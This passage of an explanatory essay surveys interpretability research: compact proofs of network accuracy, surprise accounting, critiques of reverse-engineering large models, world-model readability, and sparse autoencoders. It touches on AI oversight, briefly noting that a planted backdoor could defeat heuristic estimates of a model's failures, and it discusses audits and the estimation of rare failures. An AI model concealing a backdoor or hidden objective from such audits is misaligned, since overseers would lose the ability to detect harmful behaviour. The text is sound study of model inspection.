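Choosing five frequencies out of 56 takes 22 bits, and five coefficients at 32 bits each take 160. Allowing a few hundred more for the formula itself, the explanation comes to less than 1,000 bits, thousands of times shorter than the weights. How good a bargain this is depends on what you want to recover:

| To be recovered | Written out in full | With the formula |
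|---|---|---|
| The 12,769 answers | 87,000 bits | under 1,000 bits |
| The 1.44 million scores, in steps of 1% of their spread | 12.5 million bits | about 9.4 million bits |

The formula always gives the right answer the highest score, so the answers need no corrections, but matching the model's exact scores takes a great many. If the unexplained 5 per cent of the variance behaves like noise, the formula saves only about 2.2 of the 8.7 bits needed to record each score. The weights are a shorter description of the exact scores than the formula plus its corrections.

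The rule "add and take the remainder after dividing by 113" is even shorter than the formula and always gives the correct answer, but it would fit any network that had learned the task, whatever its method, while the formula describes how this one works. Someone who didn't know the rule could also have learned it from the formula, since the score depends on the three numbers only through $a+b-c$.

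When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error fell to about a fifth of its original value. This is good evidence that the formula captures what the network gets right, but a fully faithful description would also have reproduced the network's flaws.

The explanation is least complete for the neurons. A simple expression in waves of a single frequency accounts for over 85 per cent of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but it fits the other 79 less well. The rule for adding angles also requires multiplication, while a neuron of this kind can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain the products, but not how the neurons compute them.

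#### Why the network found a rule at all

At first, the network memorised the answers to its training questions. They need only 26,000 bits, and the network could hold about 450,000 at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in their own networks. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, it still failed on new questions, but deleting the five frequencies hurt its training answers more and more, which means that the rule was gradually taking over. The memorised answers faded and the accuracy on new questions jumped only after that.

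Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks all the weights. The rule needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks only memorised.

The length of the rule also depends on how the network is designed and trained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that one-layer transformers settle on a few frequencies, while simpler networks without attention use up to half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. Different training settings can even produce different mechanisms. A short explanation of one network therefore doesn't guarantee an equally short one for another network trained on the same task.

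### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

There are only 12,769 questions, so anyone can check the formula on all of them. In a larger network, an explanation that fits every input tried so far may fail on the next. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. Each proof contains a program that computes this percentage from the weights and an argument that the true accuracy can't be lower. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

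Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this is the longest proof. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0 per cent needs no calculation. An explanation is useful if it lets us prove a good lower bound on accuracy with much less computation than running every input. The method can only be used to evaluate explanations; as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out, they have to be found some other way.

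Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks got 99.92 per cent right on average. They all use the same method. Attention, the step that sets how much each position in the input counts, gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so 60 counts about 40 times as much as 57. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

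From this understanding they built 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group and assume the worst of them | 2 million | 70.2% |

The 34-million-operation proof relies on how attention blends its inputs. Suppose the largest number is 60 and the last is 12. If the network answers correctly both when the remaining positions hold only 5s and when they hold only 20s, it must also answer correctly when they hold one of each. The proof therefore does not need to cover inputs with four different numbers. It is about four million times shorter than running the network on every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

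Gross and colleagues got the proof down to 2 million operations by using more of what they knew about the model. The attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number and rises steadily with its own size, so they could group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the one that would do the most harm. When two parts of a calculation share an input, the bound that takes the least computation uses the worst value of that input for each part separately, even if those values could never occur together. This makes the bound too pessimistic. If one part varies mainly with the shared input, moving its average to the other part removes most of the excess pessimism. Without this step, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 35 per cent instead of 70.

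A more faithful explanation also gave a better guarantee at the same length. Some of the proofs keep only the strongest pattern in the attention weights, the one for the size of a number, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. These proofs gave tighter bounds on the networks where that pattern was most dominant.

#### Small errors that add up

The attention weights are the product of several matrices. Keeping only the main pattern of that product leaves a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but it leaves a small error in each one. Nobody knows how these errors will combine when the matrices are multiplied, so a proof has to allow for the worst case. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

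Simple sums show the same effect. A hundred errors of +1 or −1 with random signs typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but they could add up to 100. To rule out 100, we would have to explain why the signs don't line up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. If they are right, networks contain something that can't be compressed, even when their knowledge compresses well.

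### How neurons can multiply

The networks that pick the largest number have attention but no layer of neurons, and neurons are harder to compress. Ten square matrices multiplied in a row can be combined into one matrix of the same size, but not if each step also sets negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU. An explanation then has to account for all ten matrices.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the neurons of a slightly simpler adding network. This network adds modulo 59, and its attention always gives each number a weight of one half. On the dial, the average of two hands points halfway between them, at half the angle of the sum, so the neurons have to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues had already discovered this method and named it the "pizza" algorithm, but they had confirmed the doubling only by running every input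 through the network.

Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron has its own starting angle $\phi$ in the wave it receives, and almost exactly $2\phi$ in the wave it contributes to the scores. The starting angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore works like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one for each neuron, and there is an exact formula for the area (with $k$ now standing for the frequency times $2\pi/59$):

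$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the score the network needs, so a single integral replaces a list of what hundreds of neurons do for every pair of numbers.

Yip and colleagues also give a short proof, whose length grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of possible questions. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proof limits the error of the rectangles to between 48 and 70 per cent of the quantity they estimate, while the actual error is 3 to 5 per cent. The bound is meaningful, since anything under 100 per cent rules out some failures, but it is more than ten times the actual error. Yip and colleagues say this is because they don't fully understand how the network spaces its rectangles.

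When two hands point in opposite directions, their average is close to zero, and the pizza method can't tell the right answer from the wrong ones. The network's scores didn't show this weakness, and the formula without it fitted them much better (an R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Examining what the explanation left over showed that a faint second wave in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency, makes up for the weakness where it is worst.

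The account doesn't cover every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks in the same way, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. When they tested each frequency in those 100 networks separately, the rectangles came within 10 per cent of the true area in 82 per cent of cases. The original modulo-113 network uses attention that varies with the input, so the integral may not apply to it.

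### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center supported the work on compact proofs but considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run. A proof has to account for every interaction between the parts of a network, including those that don't matter, and proving that something has no structure is hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect it because the digits look random.

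The essay proposes a *heuristic explanation* as an alternative. This gives a best estimate on the assumption that the parts of a network are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a relation, and the estimate changes if someone finds more structure. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, a heuristic explanation by Gabriel Wu came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But it guarantees nothing, because a relation that nobody has noticed, such as a planted backdoor, would make the estimate wrong.

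To grade these explanations, the Alignment Research Center uses a two-part sum in bits:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

An explanation gets one bit longer each time it relies on a yes-or-no feature of the network that could have had either value. What it leaves unexplained takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to specify, where $p$ is the probability the explanation gives to what actually happened.

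The essay's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

| What someone has noticed | Cost of noticing | Left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
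| Each AND in one half also faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin flip. An OR gate gives TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, so noticing it takes one bit to record and saves many more. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves barely more than that. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE and the output is fully explained.

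Surprise accounting is meant to explain why this particular circuit behaves as it does. An ordinary two-part code only has to describe the 256 outputs, so the result would be "always TRUE", which is shorter than 23 bits' worth of gates but gives no reason for the outputs. Similarly, "add and take the remainder" only describes what the network computes, whereas the formula with the waves explains how the network computes it.

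Under this measure, if a network has memorised unrelated facts, like the entries in a telephone directory, and no explanation has a lower total than a plain list of them, then the list is a good enough explanation. The total can also indicate when to stop looking. Once it is as low as the number of bits of selection that went into producing the network, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* calls this "full understanding".

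### How far the measures reach

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal that the group has since adopted. Researchers usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on random inputs and counting. The group wants to calculate an equally good or better estimate from the network's structure, without running it on particular inputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work, describes the conjecture behind this goal, that a network's structure should always make such an estimate possible. This would be most useful for estimating rare failures, which random inputs would almost never trigger.

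So far this works for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The method in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers, and it clearly beats sampling when such networks are wide. For trained networks, the paper suggests finding a more structured distribution from which the weights could have been drawn at random. That distribution would amount to a compressed description of the weights. The group also reports progress on trained networks with two layers, but it would count it as a major breakthrough just to match random sampling on one *AlgZoo* network with only 432 parameters.

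Other researchers have worked directly on language models and accepted much weaker results. Until recently, someone had to write each compact proof by hand for one network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate the proof from a *crosscoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations of many layers as combinations of features from a single learned dictionary. The main test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The proof works in principle and gives informative bounds within a single layer of neurons, but it guarantees nothing for the whole model.

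Much of the looseness comes from features that feed into the same neuron. ReLU acts on their sum, so the effect of two features together isn't the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies about 30 per cent of a neuron's input. A penalty during training raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations, and the trade-off looked similar across models that differed in size by a factor of up to about a thousand. This may make shorter proofs possible, though a bound for the whole model would also have to cover the attention layers.

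Researchers often interpret a language model through a simpler stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations of one layer using a dictionary of features. Description length can also help to choose the size of that dictionary. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove bounds on how far a stand-in can stray from the layer it represents when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms, for models with up to 2 billion parameters. Their verification tools can't yet handle a whole model, so they treat each layer separately and estimate the range of activations that reaches it.

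In GPT-2 the gap grew towards the later layers, until the researchers doubted that the features meant much. The errors they could actually provoke grew as well, so overly cautious proofs don't fully explain the gap. Retraining one stand-in with the proof in mind cut the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90 per cent. Even so, of the 20 strongest features for a given sentence, they could prove that only two or three would stay among the strongest when the words changed. This may be due as much to GPT-2 as to the stand-in, since swapping a single word for a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21 per cent of the time.

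## Whether useful knowledge can be made small enough for people

A formula of under 1,000 bits gives every answer of the network that does modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. Nobody has found anything comparable for a language model, and some critics argue on general grounds that nobody will. They doubt that a short description of a large model exists, or that people could understand one.

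### A terabyte and a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticize attempts to reverse-engineer networks part by part, which aim for an explanation that is very detailed yet short enough for a person to hold in mind. They think it unlikely that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a reduction of more than a billion to one. If someone managed it, they argue, developers could probably make the model itself far smaller, and would not have needed such a complex system in the first place.

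In a 2018 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, researchers would have solved the problem long ago. People can't fully explain their own choices either. A driver who picks one parking space over the next may have no reason to give beyond many small impressions.

They are surely right that a paragraph could not hold everything a model knows, since arbitrary facts alone can fill a good part of its weights. The argument about needless size is weaker. The adding network's weights are thousands of times longer than the formula inside them. Anyone could now replace that network with a line of code, as the argument implies, but the training program could not write that line and needed a large network to find the rule. Language models shrink too. As Li noted, a newer one can match an older one ten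 times its size on general exams. So the consequence that seems implausible has already happened on a modest scale, though a factor of ten is far from a factor of a billion, and the smaller model is no easier to read.

Their other main objection is that a short account leaves out the edge cases. Much of a model's complexity may be there to handle cases that no simple rule gets right, and these are often the cases in which systems do harm. One of their examples is a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which the sentences that most activated one neuron shared a convincing pattern. The pattern vanished when the researchers switched to another collection of text. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the explanation held up less well when they slightly changed the task's format.

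Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI safety, says that neural networks "leak", meaning that many parts weakly influence many others and these weak influences matter to the result. Suppose researchers have worked out how an image network uses fur texture and nose shape to tell dogs from cats, and they test their account by swapping the network's internal signals for the two animals. Steiner expects the swap to be brittle because some information about the animal will get through by routes the account left out. He offers this as a prediction, not an experimental result.

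How much the lost edge cases matter depends on what people want the explanation for. Someone who has to certify that a model will never do a certain thing needs the edge cases most of all, but people who want to learn about the world can often do without them. Chemists learned a great deal from Boyle's law, which says that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, even though it fails at high pressures. The objection still partly applies to microscope AI, because its first step is to audit the model to check that it is not optimising for anything.

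### Steps that nobody can skip

Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without working through every day in between. Many ecosystems seem to allow no such shortcut. Even if each step follows a fixed rule, the only way to find their state after a thousand steps is to work through every one. The term for this is *computational irreducibility*.

Some critics of interpretability think that advanced AI systems will be irreducible too. An agent and its surroundings keep changing each other, so the fastest way to predict what the agent will do may be to run it in those surroundings. In that case, studying its internals would not make prediction any faster. These critics compare interpretability to the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a brain from its neurons up and fell far short.

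Chess provides an example of irreducible knowledge. The rules fit on a page, and a short program can build a database of the best moves in every position with only a few pieces left by working backwards from every possible checkmate. In a discussion under *davidmanheim's shortform*, a series of brief forum posts, one side observes that people can follow most of AlphaZero's games even when its style looks alien. The other replies that endgame databases contain forced wins of 50 moves that nobody can make sense of. A program has established that these moves are correct by checking all the alternatives, but they have no short explanation that a player would recognise, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

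The page of rules and the short program describe the database completely and are far shorter than it is, but they don't help anyone see why the 23rd move is right. Description length measures the number of bits in a program but not how long the program has to run, so a short description can still be useless as an explanation.

One weakness in the irreducibility argument against microscope AI is that a network processes each input in a fixed number of steps. If predicting a system really requires a thousand sequential steps, a network with a hundred layers can't perform them in one pass. It must have either memorised cases or learned regularities that hold without the detail. In a forest, for example, nobody can say which tree will fill a particular gap in the canopy, but the overall mix of species is roughly predictable. Evolutionary theory likewise explains why most species produce about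 as many sons as daughters, without following individual births. The critics accept such examples but think they are rare and narrow in scope. If so, inspecting a model of an ecosystem would reveal only a few things worth knowing, because the model would have learned few such regularities.

### A long text that people can search

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah hopes to recover readable code from a network, by a kind of compiling in reverse. He thinks the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but that it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it. He bases this on his experience that networks seem to learn meaningful features, so that anyone willing to put in the work could inspect every neuron. He contrasts this approach with most other research on explaining networks, which only tries to approximate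 what they do in particular cases.

The kernel has roughly 40 million lines. At 35 characters a line and the 25 characters a second assumed earlier, reading it once would take a little under two years nonstop. A trillion-parameter model filled with facts would take about 2,500 years, so comparing it to the kernel is optimistic unless most of the facts are left out of the text. People have reviewed larger codebases than the kernel, however. The researcher David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, points out in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* that each of the several billion lines of Google's code has been reviewed by at least three people. One person would need about 130 years to read three billion lines.

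Nobody has to read such a text from beginning to end. Wikipedia is too long for anyone to know in full, but someone who wants to learn about suspension bridges can open one article. Engineers can use game engines and epidemic simulators that no one fully understands because each engineer can look up the part that matters.

This works because people designed the parts to be separate. A programmer can repair a printer driver without reading the code for the network card, since they exchange information only through a few agreed channels. Training doesn't impose this separation on a network. If Steiner is right about the leaks, an accurate entry on one part would have to mention many others. The small story-writing model showed some sign of this, since most of a typical neuron's input came from features other than the strongest. Olah's reply addresses the complaint about length, but it depends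 on how far networks can be divided into separate parts, which no argument from principle can settle.

#### One question at a time

Explaining a model's behaviour near one input is never harder, on average, than explaining all of it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves this for explanations of limited length. With $k$ as the most bits an explanation $E$ may use, and $N(x)$ as the neighbourhood of an input $x$, the result says roughly that

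$$\text{average over }x\text{ of}\ \min_{L(E)\le k}\text{error of }E\text{ on }N(x)\ \ \le\ \min_{L(E)\le k}\text{error of }E\text{ everywhere}$$

An explanation made for one neighbourhood can do at least as well there as the best explanation of the whole model, because the whole-model explanation can also be used in that neighbourhood. The terabytes are therefore the wrong measure of how long the answer to a single question must be. A linguist who asks how a translation network divides up the past tense is asking about a tiny fraction of what the network has learned, and the answer might fit into a few pages even if an explanation of the whole network would fill a library.

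A question about the world can cover inputs that don't all belong to one neighbourhood of similar inputs. The past tense, for example, appears in millions of sentences that have little else in common, so an explanation of what the network does with one of them may not apply to the next. Asking one question at a time also gives up the chance to find things that nobody thought to ask about. People could browse a searchable text for these, but someone would first have to produce the text.

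### Keeping only what people can understand

In the discussion of his plan, davidad accepts the worry that "a useful neural network will always be larger than your understanding of it". He would use human understanding as a filter, so that people discard the parts of the machine's knowledge they can't understand before the rest can have large effects on the world. For this to work, what remains would have to be enough for the intended purpose.

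He calls this the *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis*. It holds that developers could train a model that only describes and predicts the world, and that a group of people could understand this model completely while it remained accurate enough for planning a way out of the period in which AI threatens catastrophe. The group would understand it collectively, as people understand existing science. In biology, for example, each part is understood by some scientists, though no one understands all of it.

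The hypothesis covers models of the world but not *policies*, the rules by which a system chooses its actions. He cites Go, a world simple enough to explain to a child in minutes, where the best policy can be far better than anything people understand. Chess endgames are similar, in that the rules fit on a page but the moves fill a database. For policies, he would rely on a program that proves safety properties of the whole network, so people would need to trust only the checker. The proofs described earlier are a long way from handling a whole language model.

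He admits the hypothesis is speculative. His example of a system that separates its world model from its planning is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, but nobody trained MuZero's world model to be readable. In 2024 he marked the draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to a later programme, Safeguarded AI.

In the comments, a defender of the plan says that building the world model would mostly consolidate science that people already understand, and that the ingenuity would come later, in the engineering. That makes the hypothesis easier to believe, because people can certainly follow a text made of known science. But it also gives up most of what Olah wanted from a microscope. The knowledge that passes the filter may be enough to check a plan but contain few discoveries.

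### Decoding a world model all at once

Examining a network neuron by neuron takes more work the larger the network is. Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, gives a two-part argument in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) that people might not have to do this.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that good concepts are largely a feature of the world and not of the mind that uses them. Someone who knows the temperature and pressure of a gas learns almost nothing more about one corner of the tank by tracking the molecules in another. Any system that predicts gases efficiently, whether a physicist or a network, would therefore have reason to form the concepts of temperature and pressure. On this view, people should be able to understand a model's concepts, either because they already have them or because they would eventually have arrived at them.

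The other part concerns format. Many components of an advanced system, including whatever does the planning, would need to draw on the same knowledge of the world. They could do so only if the system stored all its concepts in a consistent way, so someone who worked out the storage format would be able to read everything stored in it. He expects no such order in a system's habits and rules of thumb, because no other component needs to read them.

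*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* acknowledges that today's language models don't appear to keep their knowledge in an orderly world model with a common format. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. Editing a fact about cheese in general did not change what the model knew about particular cheeses. Ruthenis considers three explanations: that an orderly world model exists but nobody has found it, that one forms only in more capable systems, or that nothing causes networks to form one. He favours a mixture of the first two. That may be right, but then almost no failure to find the common format would count against the hypothesis. The recurrent networks that predicted grid walks without keeping a separate map are a further reason for doubt.

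#### Building the readable model directly

Ruthenis later proposed leaving neural networks out of the final product. A program would search for the shortest description of a large body of data, with length measured in a language that people can read, such as Python. The shortest description should state each regularity once and reuse it, as a well-organised textbook does. If the best concepts were unfamiliar to us, the description would have to define them in Python first, and the shortest definitions would build them up in small steps that a person could follow. A neural network written out in Python would be a poor choice, because every weight would add to the length.

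He splits the work into three problems: learning a high-level concept from its low-level parts, recognising a known pattern when it appears in a new form, and sorting raw data into sets from which a program can learn concepts. He considers the first well advanced and has only preliminary ideas about the third. His main evidence that this is possible is that people do it. They understand a country's economy through firms and markets, each simple enough to think about as a whole.

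Critics disputed that evidence, arguing that a skilled researcher often can't say what makes a question promising, and that a native speaker has to study grammar to find out which rules they follow. He replied that everything a person consciously knows is readable in his sense, including all of science. Critics countered that science is a joint effort, so only thoughts that people could put into words became part of it. One critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that a model as readable as a person's own conscious knowledge would be about as useful as an ordinary model four GPT generations older.

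Another objection cites a theorem that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published in 2006. According to the theorem, a predictor that can learn all patterns up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Ruthenis answers that something complex can still be readable, as Wikipedia is. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* makes a related point that is harder to answer. A model of everything people have written has to represent nearly everything people can discuss, so it would be hard to understand in any format. A better format would make the model easier to navigate, but there would still be as much to understand.

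Finding a short description looks like the most serious obstacle, because one can exist and still be too hard to find, as with the directory and its secret key. Ruthenis doesn't need the very shortest description, and he expects the search to be easier for real data than for encrypted data. But researchers have tried for decades to get programs to write programs that explain data, and critics noted that his plan would need a revolution in that field. He answers that he would use different tools, most of which do not exist yet.

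### Whether better models are easier to read

If models are going to know more than people do, it matters whether they become easier or harder to interpret as they improve. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a common sceptical view that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until the explanations are useless.

Olah predicts that as models become more capable, they get harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models are easy to read. In linear regression, for example, each input has one coefficient, which measures how much it counts. Somewhat larger models are confusing, he thinks, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become cleaner. He found InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet from 2012.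 Beyond human level, he expects models to use alien concepts that are harder for people to understand. Hubinger thought that this last decline might not happen if people had AI assistants to help them read the models.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand the features of six image models. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were classifiers trained on labelled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections for many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All four are in the same size class as ViT-B.

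The researchers first had to correct the usual test. In earlier studies, people saw pictures that activated a neuron strongly and pictures that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new pictures would activate it. When Colin's team replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, people should have scored 50 per cent. They scored 60 per cent for one network and 53.6 per cent for another, because they could rule out the wrong picture without knowing what the neuron responded to. When the team measured scores against these baselines, the ranking of the two networks reversed.

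In the new test, sparse autoencoders split each model's final activations into thousands of features. For each of 559 varied images, the researchers chose the three features that mattered most to the model's classification. Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates the feature, along with nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click no better than chance scored 50 points. Others described the feature in words. The researchers used language and image models to score how well each description fitted the photographs (about 0.19 by chance) and how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

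| Model | Trained on | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

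All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B on every measure, although they classify images more accurately. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last on pointing and on agreement. Evidently, people can misunderstand a feature that seems clear to them.

These results don't fit the rising part of Olah's curve very well. ViT-B scores higher than its smaller version on pointing and agreement, as he would expect, but that is only one pair of models. Across all six models, the correlation between pointing scores and classification accuracy was −0.48. Colin and colleagues conclude that readability and capability are largely unrelated, but six models are too few to show that. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.5, so readability could still fall steeply or rise moderately with capability. They suggest that the foundation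 models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but mean little to people. That would put these models past the peak of Olah's curve, but the study has no separate evidence that the features are superhuman. It also tested single features, so it doesn't measure how long an explanation of a whole model would be.

Models with more concentrated features were more readable. Those whose features are active in a small region of the picture, such as an eye or a wheel, scored much better than those whose features spread over the whole scene. The correlation between concentration and pointing score was 0.91. DINOv3's developers deliberately trained it to keep its features local. It is among the most capable of the six models, and it scored almost nine points higher on pointing than DINOv2. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the cause, but it suggests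 that readability depends partly on what developers train for.

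## Splitting activations into features

Colin and colleagues tested how well people understand image models by showing them features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Single neurons are often confusing because many respond to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than a layer has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

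### More features than neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network has to keep track of whether a text mentions cats, chairs or bread. It can't give each subject its own neuron, but it can give each one a direction, spaced like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Chair | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bread | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A text about cats sets the activations to (1, 0), and the checks correctly give 1 for cat and 0 for the other two. A text about a cat on a chair sets them to the sum of the first two rows, (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for cat and chair each give only 0.5. If a text covers all three subjects, the rows add up to zero and the later layer can detect none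 of them. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. Someone who studied neuron 1 alone would find that its activation falls for both chairs and bread, and might look for something the two have in common.

Larger layers can represent many more features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a code in which one pair of neurons stands for cat, another for chair and a third for bread. A layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 50 million pairs. The overlaps between features also shrink as layers grow. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, passes 2,304 activations from layer to layer, and two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by 2 per cent (1/√2304). If a hundred other features are active at full strength, their errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 20 per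 cent, so the network can still detect whether a feature is present.

Olah (2023) wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that his team at Anthropic was trying to solve superposition first, as a foundation for its more ambitious aims.

### A dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. Researchers record the activations $x$ of one layer on a large body of text and train the SAE to rebuild them from a few features at a time, while leaving the original model unchanged. The first half, the *encoder*, calculates how strongly each feature is present. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

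$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The list $c$ has one entry for each feature, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The second half, the *decoder*, turns the list back into activations:

$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,c+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

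$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i c_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, $\lambda$ times the total strength of the active features.

The two-neuron layer shows why the sparsity term is necessary. The dictionary can rebuild the activations (1, 0) exactly with cat at strength 1, or with cat at 2, chair at 1 and bread at 1, because the extra amounts cancel. The total strengths are 1 and 4, so the sparsity term penalises the second reconstruction more. Training also has to find the directions, and researchers hope that the ones that rebuild millions of activations accurately with the least total strength are the ones the network uses.

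The sparsity term also makes feature strengths too low. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the loss is lowest when cat has a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, because the small reconstruction error adds less to the loss than the reduced sparsity penalty removes. Newer designs avoid this. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and discards the rest, while JumpReLU discards any feature below a learned threshold.

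### Putting names to features

Training produces numbered features without names. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions two ways to find out what a feature means. Researchers can collect the inputs that activate it most, or change its strength and watch what the model does. Anthropic used the second method on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Amplifying the feature made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

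People can't inspect millions of features one at a time, so language models write most of the labels. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe the standard procedure:

1. A language model reads passages that activate the feature strongly, passages that activate it at various lower levels, and random passages that don't activate it. It then describes what the feature responds to.
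2. Given this description and a new set of passages, the model estimates how strongly each passage activates the feature.
3. The label's score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values. It is 1 if the model puts the passages in the right order and about 0 if the description is no help.

Passages that activate a feature less strongly matter because the strongest examples alone can make it look much more specific than it is. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers who looked more closely found that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection.

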